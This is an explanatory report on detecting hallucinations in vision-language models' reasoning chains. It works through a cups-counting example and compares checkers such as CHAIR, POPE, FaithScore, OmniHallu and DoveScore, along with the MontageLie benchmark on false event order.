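# Detecting hallucinations in the step-by-step reasoning of vision-language models

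## What is being checked: images, answers and reasoning steps

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text. Some researchers say "multimodal large language model" instead, a name that also covers systems for sound and video. In the common design, software cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A language model takes these vectors together with the words of the question and writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude accept images, and people use such systems to read charts, describe photographs and examine X-rays.

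Many VLMs write out a series of steps before they give a final answer. This series is a reasoning chain. Take a photograph of five cups. Two are blue, and one of the other three lies on its side. The question is how many cups stand upright once you remove the blue ones. A good chain runs:

1. There are five cups.
2. Two are blue.
3. One of the others lies on its side.
4. Removing the blue cups leaves three.
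5. Two stand upright.

Steps 1, 2 and 3 are perception steps, which describe something visible in the image. Steps 4 and 5 are inference steps (some papers say "reasoning steps"), which derive something from earlier steps. Step 4 uses steps 1 and 2, and step 5 uses steps 3 and 4. Drawing an arrow from each step to every step that uses it produces a dependency graph, a diagram without loops. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact rule for the arrows. The premises of a step are earlier steps that are together enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any one were removed. Steps 1 and 2 are both premises of step 4, since "five cups" alone is not enough to work out how many remain.

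This type of puzzle also appears in *CLEVR-Math* (2022), a dataset of questions about scenes of coloured shapes. In some of its question templates, the model must remove all objects of some kind and then say how many are left.

### What counts as a hallucination

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, define a VLM's hallucination as text that is inconsistent with the image or with established world knowledge. A model that mistakes a picture of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, for example, contradicts world knowledge. They divide inconsistencies with the image into object-level errors (the type, number or location of objects), attribute-level errors (properties such as colour, shape and posture) and scene-level errors (how objects relate to each other). Miscounting the cups is an object-level error, and reporting the fallen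 cup as upright is an attribute-level error.

*OmniHallu* (2026) uses a shorter rule, under which an output is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or does not support. A model that reports a sixth cup hidden behind a jug has therefore hallucinated even if the cup is there, because nothing in the photograph shows it.

Usage varies on whether a bad inference from accurate observations counts as a hallucination. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of text-only work, found that some researchers use the term only for claims the source does not support, while the more common definition also includes nonsensical text. *MIRAGE* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucinations caused by misreading the image from those caused by faulty reasoning, and *HalluScope* (2026) sorts twelve finer types under the same two headings.

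In this report, a hallucination is content in an answer that the image, or the steps given as its basis, does not support. This definition includes slips in subtraction, which are arguably ordinary mistakes, so it may stretch the word. It is still practical, because a misreading quickly turns into a wrong sum within a chain, and anyone who relies on the chain ends up with a false statement whether the model misread the image or miscalculated.

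### A one-line answer, a caption and a chain

A one-line answer is the easiest thing to check, because it only has to be compared with an answer key. But the model may have reached the right answer by luck. Suppose it counts six cups instead of five and reports two fallen cups instead of one. It then calculates 6 − 2 − 2 instead of 5 − 1 − 2, and both equal 2. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that scoring only outcomes cannot distinguish systems that build correct intermediate steps from systems that exploit shortcuts. At least in text, correct answers with invalid reasoning are not rare on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics on which the rate of invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8%.

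A caption such as "Five cups, two of them blue, one lying down" can be worded correctly in many ways, so an answer key is of little use. The usual remedy is to split the text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. This caption contains three, one of which is "two of the cups are blue". A checker then compares each claim with the image, as most existing detectors do in some form. This check is set-based, meaning it scores each object or claim alone and ignores order and dependence. That loses very little for a caption of a still photograph, because reordering the claims does not change whether the caption is true.

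A chain is different because its later statements depend on its earlier ones. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) criticize detectors for treating each answer as "an unordered set of facts" and argue that chains need their own measure. Four faulty or rearranged versions of the cups chain illustrate the difference.

### Variant A: a miscount at the start

In variant A, the model states in step 1 that there are six cups. It then states in step 4 that removing the two blue ones leaves four, and in step 5 that three of those stand upright. The answer and these three of the five steps are wrong, but the model made only one mistake, the count in step 1. The subtractions in steps 4 and 5 are correct, but they start from that wrong count.

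Steps 4 and 5 here are inherited errors: wrong steps that follow correctly from an earlier wrong step. In a puzzle from *SimpleOCR* (2026), two models had to remove all small balls and then all blue rubber things from a scene, and count what was left. The scene held a small blue cube, a large blue sphere, a small green sphere and a large grey cube, so the correct answer was two. One model wrote that the large blue sphere also appeared to be rubber, removed it along with the blue cube, and correctly counted the one object it had left. In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), two chains for the same question differ on whether the image has any small green metal object to subtract, so at least one of them relies on a false description of the image, even if its arithmetic is correct.

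How should an annotator label step 4 of variant A? There is no agreed answer, and published datasets differ:

- *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the problem by discarding everything after the first incorrect step. Only step 1 would survive.
- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound, marks a later step as incorrect if it uses the earlier error to push the argument forward, and gives it the error type of the original mistake. Steps 4 and 5 would both count as wrong, under the same heading as the miscount. A step that merely restated the situation would stay correct.
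- Mukherjee and colleagues use a separate label, "accumulation error", for a step that is valid in isolation but has a faulty premise.

The separate label seems the most useful for repairing the chain, because a reader who sees it knows to correct step 1 and redo the sums rather than look for a flaw in the subtraction. Applying it requires knowing which steps depend on which, and that knowledge also seems to help find errors. When Mukherjee and colleagues had language models verify each step against only its premises, error identification on text-only mathematics problems improved by 6 to 16 percentage points.

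### Variant B: a wrong inference from true steps

In variant B, steps 1 to 4 are right, but step 5 is the false statement that three cups stand upright. It does not account for the fallen cup reported in step 3. A set-based check might well catch the error, since the checker can look at the photograph and count the upright cups that are not blue. But it cannot distinguish a misperception from a failure to use step 3. For that, the checker needs to see step 5 alongside its premises.

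Dong and colleagues built their benchmark around this failure, keeping 1,329 questions on which three open models described the image accurately but often reasoned badly. They count faulty reasoning as "logical hallucination" even when the surface facts are correct, and found it in 78.9% of cases for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model (3 billion parameters) and 47.7% for the largest (72 billion). Those rates are high partly because the questions were hand-picked for this purpose, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The results therefore show that the failure occurs, but are little guide to how often it occurs in current models.

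In a smaller but more informative experiment in the same work, Dong and colleagues corrected the chains by hand for about a tenth of the commonly misanswered questions, then had the models reconsider their answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12.1% to 68.5%. The rise is not very surprising, since a corrected chain comes close to containing the answer. Oddly, the model still got 31.5% of the answers wrong with a correct chain to work from. This failure is variant B or something very near it.

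### Variants C and D: the same true statements, reordered

Variant C has the steps in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4. Every statement is true and the answer is right, but the conclusion comes before its grounds. Variant D has the order 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, with step 3 slightly reworded (such as "one of the cups that are not blue lies on its side"). Nothing is wrong with variant D, because observations can come in any order as long as they come before the inferences that need them.

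Any method that scores the statements one by one and adds up the results gives C and D the same score. Counting the pairs of steps that have swapped places relative to the original chain does not solve the problem. Variant C has two such pairs and variant D has three, so D looks worse even though it is the faultless chain. Of the 120 possible orders of the five steps, a fair check must accept exactly the eight that respect the dependencies, in which step 5 comes last, step 4 follows steps 1 and 2, and step 3 comes anywhere before step 5.

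Variant C gives its conclusion before its reasons, which is at least a warning sign in a chain that claims to work out its answer, though this order is common and often good style in other writing. A VLM writes from left to right, so when it wrote "two stand upright", the text of steps 3 and 4 did not exist yet and could not have been the source of the number. The number may have come from sound computation inside the model or from a guess, and readers cannot tell which from the written chain.

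Lee and Hockenmaier call a step coherent if the earlier steps supply what it presupposes. A chain can fail this criterion because a step is missing or because the steps are out of order. If step 5 relies on step 3, deleting step 3 leaves step 5 true but without a premise it needs. Lee and Hockenmaier concede that coherence is more subjective than their other criteria. Annotators of the same science questions have disagreed over whether a chain needs to state that a part of something is present in that thing.

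### Judges and scores

Checking thousands of chains by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a judge model, which grades another model's output. For example, a judge given the photograph and step 2 assesses whether two cups are blue. A judge can misread the photograph too, so careful studies compare its judgments with people's. Dong and colleagues report an average difference of 7.5% between their automatic scores and those of three experts, on 100 responses. But their judges were text-only models that compared each chain with prepared correct ones, so the figure doesn't show how closely judges match experts when they have to look at an image.

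Research in this field repeatedly uses four metrics to rate detectors. Suppose a detector flags steps 1 and 2 of variant A, where steps 1, 4 and 5 are wrong.

- Precision is the share of flagged steps that are really wrong. Here it is one of two, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of wrong steps that the detector flagged. Here it is one of three, or 33%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Here it is 40%.
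- AUROC is for detectors that output a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a random bad example gets a higher score than a random good one, so 50% is guessing. If two bad chains score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the bad chain scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 75%.

These numbers depend on the labels at least as much as on the detector. If the annotators had marked steps 4 and 5 as correct because the subtraction is sound, the same two flags would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%.

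Dong and colleagues instead use the same terms to measure the overlap between a model's steps and a list of correct ones, so recall is the share of the listed steps that the model wrote down. OpenAI's o1 had the best answer accuracy in their comparison (49.7%), but its step F1 was 41.3, against 51.5 for a Gemini model that answered slightly fewer questions correctly. They think this is probably because o1 writes shorter, more summarised chains. A model can therefore get a low step F1 just by leaving steps out.

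### Three questions

A full check of a reasoning chain must establish whether each perception step is true of the image, whether each inference follows from the steps it uses, and whether each step comes after those it depends on.

| Variant | Perception steps true? | Inferences follow? | Steps come after what they need? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No: step 1 | Yes | Yes | Three (wrong) |
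| B | Yes | No: step 5 | Yes | Three (wrong) |
| C | Yes | Yes | No: step 5 precedes 3 and 4 | Two (right) |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two (right) |

The questions closely match groundedness, validity and coherence, three of the four criteria in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey. The fourth, utility, is whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. It does not belong on the list here because a step can be useless without being a hallucination. For example, if the table is brown, the step "The table is brown" is true even though it does not help to count the cups.

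## Checking claims one at a time: OmniHallu and its predecessors

Set-based checking began with one-sentence image captions, years before VLMs wrote long reasoning chains. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, wanted to know how often captioning models name things that are not in the picture. They proposed a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

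- Per object: hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- Per sentence: sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

One model described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption names three objects and one is absent, so the per-object score is 1/3. A program uses a list of synonyms to map the caption's words to 80 object categories, then looks for each category in the image's object labels and in captions that people wrote for it. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model.

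CHAIR checks only whether the objects mentioned are present in the image. All four variants of the cups chain mention cups, and the photograph contains cups, so all four get a perfect score of 0.

Rohrbach and colleagues also noticed that one false object can lead to another. They compared a model's captions with those it wrote when they blocked it from naming absent objects. The words after a hallucinated object differed 47.3% of the time. For example, after hallucinating a cat, the model sometimes hallucinated a chair too. CHAIR counts the cat and the chair as separate errors and does not record that one led to the other.

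CHAIR scores also vary with the wording of the instruction and favour short captions, according to *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). That paper introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present. The rest are about absent objects, which POPE picks at random, from those most common in the dataset, or from those that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions, which uses 500 images from each of three datasets and asks six questions per image for each of the three ways of picking absent objects.

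POPE is easy to score, but it tests a model's answers to new questions instead of the text it has already written. A model can correctly answer that there is a cup and still miscount the cups in its reasoning chain. Researchers still use both CHAIR and POPE. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies CHAIR to detailed image descriptions, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses POPE to test a training method.

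*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks atomic claims instead of objects, so it can also cover counts, colours and relations. ChatGPT selects the parts of an answer that describe the image and discards the rest, which Jing and colleagues call "analytical". It then splits the descriptive parts into atomic claims, and a VLM checks whether the image supports each one. The score is the share of claims that the VLM marks as supported.

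FaithScore would leave much of a reasoning chain unchecked, because the analytical parts it discards are largely the inference steps. Discarding analytical parts makes sense for answers that mix description with general knowledge.

FaithScore had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR (1 would be a perfect match). The comparison somewhat favours FaithScore, because the human raters followed almost the same procedure as the metric. They skipped the analytical parts and labelled each atomic claim, and their rating from 1 to 5 depended only on the share of false claims.

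### How OmniHallu works

*OmniHallu*, from September 2026, is a more elaborate version of the same idea. It covers images, video and sound, and can also check whether a generated image matches its prompt. For a text about an image, it works in three stages:

1. **Splitting:** GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, breaks the text into atomic claims, each of which must make sense by itself.
2. **Verification:** Different tools ("experts") check different types of claim. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a program that finds objects in an image from a text description, checks whether objects exist. Three VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1) judge claims about attributes, relations and events, and the majority wins.
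3. **Aggregation:** GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, receives the claims, the votes and each expert's evidence. It then gives a final label with an explanation.

For example, the three VLMs each check the claim "two of the cups are blue". If two accept it and one rejects it, the vote supports the claim, but GPT-5.2 also receives the evidence from the model that rejected it.

The later stages depend on the splitting, because a missing claim never gets checked and a repeated claim counts twice in an average. On 300 samples across images, video and sound, GPT-4.1's claims had a coverage of 0.92 and a redundancy of 1.15 against human reference claims. Presumably, they captured 92% of the reference claims and included about 15% more claims than necessary. For images alone, the figures were better, at 0.96 and 1.08.

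Neither figure measures whether the connections between claims are preserved. For example, splitting "Two are blue, so three are left" into self-contained statements removes the "so".

### What OmniHallu achieves

The accompanying benchmark has 10,000 samples with a label for every claim. Its texts about photographs come from four VLMs and contain 4.2 claims on average. Three annotators reviewed each sample, and about 24% of samples were removed because the three didn't all agree. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the benchmark easier than real use, because people tend to disagree about the hard cases.

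The main metric is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound claims. On image captions, OmniHallu scored 82.95. The best competing system, UNIHD, is an earlier claim-splitting system that ran on GPT-4.1 and scored 78.88. When OmniHallu also used GPT-4.1 for aggregation, it scored 78.44, so its lead on captions seems to come from using a stronger model rather than from its design.

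The design looks better on video and sound, where OmniHallu beat the best baseline by 1.3 to 1.9 points even with GPT-4.1. But those baselines were single open models that checked claims without outside tools, so they were easier to beat.

The best evidence for checking claims separately is that macro F1 fell by 7.93 points when the aggregator had to judge whole captions instead. Removing the vote among several experts lowered macro F1 by 5.31 points. Checking each claim also lets the reader see which part of a long description is false.

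Claim checking also scales cheaply because it needs no prepared correct answer and a system can check many claims at the same time. OmniHallu costs about $0.12 and takes 15 seconds per sample. The researchers also trained a small model to decide the clear cases and pass the rest to the experts, which reduced this to about $0.05 and 6 seconds. Macro F1 with this filter was 80.52, which is not directly comparable with the 82.95 for captions because the filtered score is not broken down by task.

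Most of the remaining errors on images involved small or partly hidden objects and subtle differences in attributes. Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. Claims about relations were the hardest to judge, and claims about whether objects exist were the easiest.

### Why the order of the claims has no effect

Suppose a text contains n claims. Let v(c) be 1 if the checker accepts claim c and 0 if it rejects it. A set-based score is the average of these verdicts:

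score = (v(c₁) + v(c₂) + … + v(cₙ)) / n

The checker computes v(c) from the claim and the image alone, so v(c) does not depend on where the claim appears in the text. Reordering the claims changes neither the sum of these values nor n, so every order of the cups chain gets the same score, including orders that violate the dependencies.

The same argument applies to OmniHallu's all-or-nothing definition of a hallucination, since a false claim is still in the text after someone rearranges it.

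Giving more weight to early or late claims does not help either. Every claim in variants C and D is true, so every verdict is 1, and any weighted average of ones is 1.

A checker can still test order when a claim states it, as in "the man sat down before the dog arrived". The language model that OmniHallu uses for aggregation could also, in principle, detect that a conclusion comes before its reasons, but the benchmark has no labels for this, so its results give no evidence that it does. On text, claim checkers do fail when true statements appear in a misleading order, as the MontageLie benchmark in the next section shows.

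Suppose an ideal checker treats each step of the cups chain as one claim and always judges it correctly. The table also includes the lucky chain from the previous section, in which two miscounts cancel out. The last column leaves out the inference steps, as FaithScore might.

| Chain | Original mistakes | All steps | Perception steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: miscount at the start | 1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
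| B: wrong inference | 1 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| C: conclusion too early | 0, but badly ordered | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| D: harmless reordering | 0 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Lucky chain | 2 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

A and B each contain one original mistake, but A loses three points and B loses one. The checker penalizes A's miscount in step 1 and again in each of the two errors that follow from it. If the model had made five more false statements based on the same count, A would score 2 of 10. The lucky chain contains two original mistakes and reaches the right answer, but it gets the same score as A.

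These verdicts are still useful to someone who only wants to know which sentences to distrust, since steps 1, 4 and 5 of variant A are false. They are less useful for repairing the chain, because they do not separate the original mistake from the inherited errors. Checking only the perception steps gives A a fairer score but gives B a perfect one.

### Prerequisites between claims

Claims can be linked to one another and still be checked individually against the image. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does this for text-to-image systems, to check whether a generated image matches its prompt. Earlier methods turned the prompt into questions and asked a VLM each one separately, which sometimes produced contradictory answers, such as that there is no motorcycle but the motorcycle is blue.

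Cho and colleagues had a language model write the questions and link each one to those that presuppose a "yes" to it. If the VLM answers "no" to "Is there a motorcycle?", then "Is the motorcycle blue?" automatically counts as "no".

With a VLM called PaLI, this rule raised agreement with people's answers to individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8%. The correlation with people's overall ratings of the images barely changed (0.570 without the rule and 0.571 with it), perhaps because an image with no motorcycle already gets a low score. So the arrows seem to help more with identifying what is wrong than with ranking images.

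These arrows mark prerequisites, whereas the arrows between reasoning steps mark reasons. A motorcycle has to exist before we can ask about its colour, but its existence is no reason to think it is blue. In the cups chain, steps 1 and 2 do give a reason for step 4. The method also still averages the answers at the end. One answer can now affect another, but an answer's position in the text has no effect, so C and D would still get the same score.

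Cho and colleagues also tested a version that drops the void questions instead of counting them as "no". It reached 71.4% agreement. They did not apply it to reasoning chains, but it would give a sensible result for the cups if the arrows ran from premises to conclusions. In variant A, step 1 is false, so steps 4 and 5 would drop out and the score would be 2 of 3. Variant B would stay at 4 of 5, so each chain would lose one point for its one mistake. However, a new mistake in step 4 or 5 of variant A would go unnoticed. EngJudge, a later detector, instead scores how errors propagate through a dependency graph.

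### Mentions that make no claim

A checker can also go wrong before it looks at the image, by misreading what the text claims. In October 2026, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, pointed out that "a bench for people to sit on" mentions people without claiming that any are in the picture. They call such mentions non-assertive and distinguish four types:

- purpose, as with the bench
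- depiction ("a painting of a ship")
- negation ("no cars are visible")
- hedging ("possibly a remote control")

Hsu and colleagues collected 25,497 object mentions from captions by five VLMs and had GPT-4o label each one from the text alone. CHAIR counted 46–54% of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, depending on the VLM. Hsu and colleagues also tested twelve detectors, most of which use signals from inside the VLM. With thresholds set to flag 10% of the correct claims about objects, the detectors flagged 14% to 80% of the non-assertive mentions.

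The problem has grown as models have improved. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the five, hallucinated in 28.2% of its claims about objects, compared with 5.7–8.9% for the four newer models. But the newer models hedge, negate and describe pictures within pictures more often. Non-assertive mentions make up 28–37% of what CHAIR counts as hallucinations in their captions, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. A developer could therefore improve a model's CHAIR score by training it to hedge less, even if it hallucinated as often as before.

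THRONE uses a language model to judge whether a caption implies that each object exists. It handled most negations correctly but still counted 55–62% of hedged mentions as hallucinations.

For LLaVA-1.5, retraining five detectors with about 100 non-assertive examples reduced false flags to 4–6%. Detectors for the newer models needed five to ten times as many examples for a similar result, and they then caught fewer real hallucinations. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, one detector's recall fell from 64% to 51%. This may be partly because the newer models word their hedges differently when the object is absent, so a non-assertive mention of an absent object resembles a real hallucination.

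Reasoning chains also contain statements that describe an imagined scene rather than the image, such as step 4 of the cups chain, "Removing the blue cups leaves three". If the splitting step shortened this to "there are three cups", the checker would find five in the photograph and reject a correct step. Hsu and colleagues studied only objects in captions, so their results do not show how often this happens, but it could happen in any puzzle that asks what would be left after a change.

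## True statements in a false order: MontageLie

As the previous section showed, reordering the claims in a text cannot change a set-based score. To test how much this matters in practice, *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of story summaries in which every event is true but the sequence is wrong. It is named after montage, the film technique of rearranging real scenes to create new meaning. The benchmark contains only text, so a checker's mistakes cannot come from misreading an image. Because no events are invented, a checker has to notice the wrong order to recognize that a summary is false.

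In the MontageLie example, Mike hits Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. The false version puts the movies first. Each of the three statements is still true, but a reader would now think Mike hit Amy because she went out with John.

### Building the false summaries

The benchmark starts from 1,303 pairs of a long text and its summary. Of these, 637 come from a collection of literary texts (BookSum) and 666 from transcripts of television series (SummScreen). The long texts average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. For each pair, Zheng and colleagues made four false summaries in three stages:

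1. **Splitting:** gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, breaks the true summary into a chronological list of events.
2. **Shuffling:** A program reorders the list until a chosen share of the pairs of events is reversed.
3. **Rewriting:** gpt-4o-mini writes a new summary from the shuffled list, one event at a time. Its instructions say that each new event happens after everything already written.

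The third stage makes the text assert a false sequence, which is different from mentioning events in an unusual order.

The second stage measures the shuffle degree. A list of n events contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is inverted if its events appear in the reverse of their true order.

shuffle degree = inverted pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

A value of 0 means the true order and 1 means a complete reversal. The example with Amy has three pairs, two of which are inverted, so its shuffle degree is 2/3. Zheng and colleagues use four bands, and a lower shuffle degree makes the lie harder to detect:

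| Difficulty | Shuffle degree | Inverted pairs in a list of 10 events (45 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 36–40 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 25–29 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 14–18 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 3–6 |

The benchmark also needs a control, because a truthful story can begin at the end. For this control, gpt-4o-mini paraphrased every summary, true or false, using a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, while keeping the meaning. The checkers gave the paraphrases much the same scores as the originals. This suggests that checkers that read the whole text don't mistake a change in narrative order for a false statement, but a set-based checker passes the control automatically because it ignores order.

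Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, reviewed 200 false summaries and 200 paraphrases. In every band, at least 96% of the false summaries differed in meaning from the true one, and at least 98% kept the events intact. The paraphrases did about as well. However, the annotators labelled only five stories in common, and on those they agreed 75% of the time about whether a paraphrase had changed the narrative structure.

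### Why the finest splitter does worst

Zheng and colleagues ran existing checkers on the benchmark and measured how well each separated true summaries from false ones. FactScore splits a text into atomic claims and checks each against the source, much as FaithScore does for images. AlignScore and two versions of SummaC check whole sentences. ROUGE-1 only counts the words a summary shares with its source. The table also includes DoveScore, their own checker, which the next subsection explains. All figures are AUROC in percent, so random guessing would score 50.

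| Checker | Unit it checks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore with gpt-4o-mini | Atomic claim | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| SummaC-ZS | Sentence | 51.13 | 51.69 | 51.96 | 51.70 | 51.62 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentence | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
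| gpt-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore with gpt-4o-mini | Claims and their order | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FactScore scores 13.78 points lower than the judge that reads the whole text. Both use gpt-4o-mini, so the likely cause is that FactScore splits the summary into separate statements and loses their order, which the whole-text judge still has. Once FactScore has separated "Mike hit Amy" from "Amy went to the movies with John", it finds support for both statements and gives the false summary a perfect score. It gave uniformly high scores to true and false summaries.

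Zheng and colleagues suggest that AlignScore and SummaC beat FactScore because sentences are larger units than atomic claims. That is plausible, since a sentence can contain two events and the word "after". But checkers that detect wrong sequences should do better when more pairs are inverted, and AlignScore's results are almost the same in all four bands. It may be detecting style instead, because people wrote the original summaries and gpt-4o-mini wrote the false ones. ROUGE-1 ignores word order and still averages 53.96, which can only come from differences in wording. The whole-text judge's score does fall as the shuffling becomes subtler, as we would expect if it is using the order.

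Even so, 64.23% is poor, because the judge would often rate a false summary at least as highly as the true one. Larger models did no better in this comparison, with Qwen3-32B averaging 63.49% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 averaging 58.71%. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters were close to guessing. The scores may be low partly because Zheng and colleagues asked the judges whether the source supported the statements in the summary and did not mention order. A more explicit prompt might have produced better results.

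Another possible remedy is to write the missing relations back into the claims. The claim splitter in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison. "Mike hit Amy" might then become "Mike hit Amy after she went to the movies with John", which a checker can reject without seeing the other claims. But the splitter has to recognise relations that the text may only imply, and a long story contains too many pairs of events to write out every relation.

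### How DoveScore adds order

DoveScore (Descriptive and Ordered-Event Verification Score) keeps the separate claims but adds a check of their sequence. A language model splits the text into descriptive facts, which have no place in time, and event facts, which do. It checks each fact against the source. It then sorts the event facts that passed into two lists, one in the order of the source and one in the order of the summary. The shuffle degree between the lists gives the order score:

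- E = the share of event facts that are correct
- O = 1 − shuffle degree
- P = the share of descriptive facts that are correct
- w = event facts / all facts

DoveScore = w × E × O + (1 − w) × P

Suppose the false summary about Amy also calls her "a beautiful girl", as the source does. It then contains three event facts and one descriptive fact, so w is 3/4. All four facts are correct, so E and P are both 1. Two of the three pairs of events are inverted, so O is 1/3. The result is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5, whereas a set-based check would give 1.

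DoveScore averages 65.25%, which is 14.8 points above FactScore and more than 8 points above the best sentence-based checker. It is only about one point above gpt-4o-mini reading the whole text, even though DoveScore specifically checks the order of events and gpt-4o-mini had no instructions to do so. DoveScore's main advantage over a plain judge is therefore that it can show which events are false and which are out of place.

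In the extreme band, DoveScore falls slightly below the same model judging the whole text (57.87% against 58.57%). This may be because the formula penalizes light shuffling so little. A shuffle degree of 0.05 to 0.15 lowers O only to between 0.95 and 0.85. If the fact checker wrongly rejects one true event out of ten, E drops to 0.9, which affects the score about as much as the lie does. Sorting mistakes add more noise, and Zheng and colleagues say the sorter is the component that most needs improvement. The formula also gives every inverted pair the same weight, so a swap that reverses who is to blame lowers the score no more than a trivial one.

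### Later tests on text

MontageLie tested checkers from 2025 or earlier on events that a program had shuffled. Errors of order also arise without shuffling. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that turns mental-health records into patient histories. Across 52 of its summaries, an automatic judge found only 5 distorted claims but 257 events placed at the wrong time, about 4% of all events. Every summary received the top mark for faithfulness despite these errors.

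Newer judges are better than guessing at finding errors in long stories, but they are far from reliable. *LongNovel* (2026) tests them on summaries of novels and shares some source material with MontageLie. GPT-5.2-chat, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67–83%, depending on the model and the length of the text. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on sound summaries and its accuracy on faulty ones, so guessing would score 50%. The scores pool eight types of error, only one of which concerns time, so they are a rough guide to how good newer judges are but do not show how well they would do on MontageLie.

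*Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test of order itself. Its benchmark, ChronoFake, has 30,706 news-style articles about real events from Wikipedia. About a third misstate the order of events. In one, the post office in Ebor closes and reopens before it first opens. Another third tell the events in order, and the rest use flashbacks but make the true order clear.

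Two systems that retrieve evidence for an article's claims reached accuracies of 74.6% and 76.5%, a small improvement on the 67.7% that a system would get by calling every article true. Wang and colleagues' system, DelSA, reached 89.2%. It works out the chronology that the article asserts, dates the events from retrieved evidence and compares the two.

That result supports checking order explicitly, but two others weaken that support. A classifier given the article but no evidence reached 81.9%, so many of the false articles can probably be identified by their wording alone. And when Wang and colleagues trained DelSA only on other fake-news datasets, its accuracy on ChronoFake fell to 69.7%. A system that has learned to compare timelines should lose much less accuracy on new articles.

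### From stories to deductions

The source for a story about Amy records the one true order of events, but the photograph of the cups contains no sequence of reasoning steps. DoveScore's sorter would therefore have nothing to compare a chain with unless someone first prepared a correct one. CRYSTAL, a benchmark covered in a later section, scores the order of visual reasoning steps against steps prepared in advance.

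Even with a prepared chain, the shuffle degree would be the wrong measure, because a deduction usually has several correct orders. Readers of a story assume that events told earlier happened earlier, and often that they caused the later ones, so a wrong order misleads readers about what happened. Putting a conclusion before its premises is a milder fault, because it doesn't misrepresent the photograph.

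DoveScore's split between descriptions and events could partly solve this problem. Perception steps could count as descriptive facts, which can come in any order, and inference steps as events. The table below applies this idea to variants C and D, and to a chain that opens with step 4, "Removing the blue cups leaves three". The last column instead counts how many of the dependency graph's four arrows point from a later step to an earlier one.

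| Order of the steps | O for all steps | O for inference steps only | Arrows that point backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| D: 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

As in the first section, counting swapped pairs among all the steps ranks D below C. Scoring only the inference steps corrects this, but gives a perfect score to the chain that opens with step 4, because step 4 still comes before step 5. Only the arrows distinguish D from both faulty chains, and MontageLie has no labels for such arrows.

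### Rearranging images

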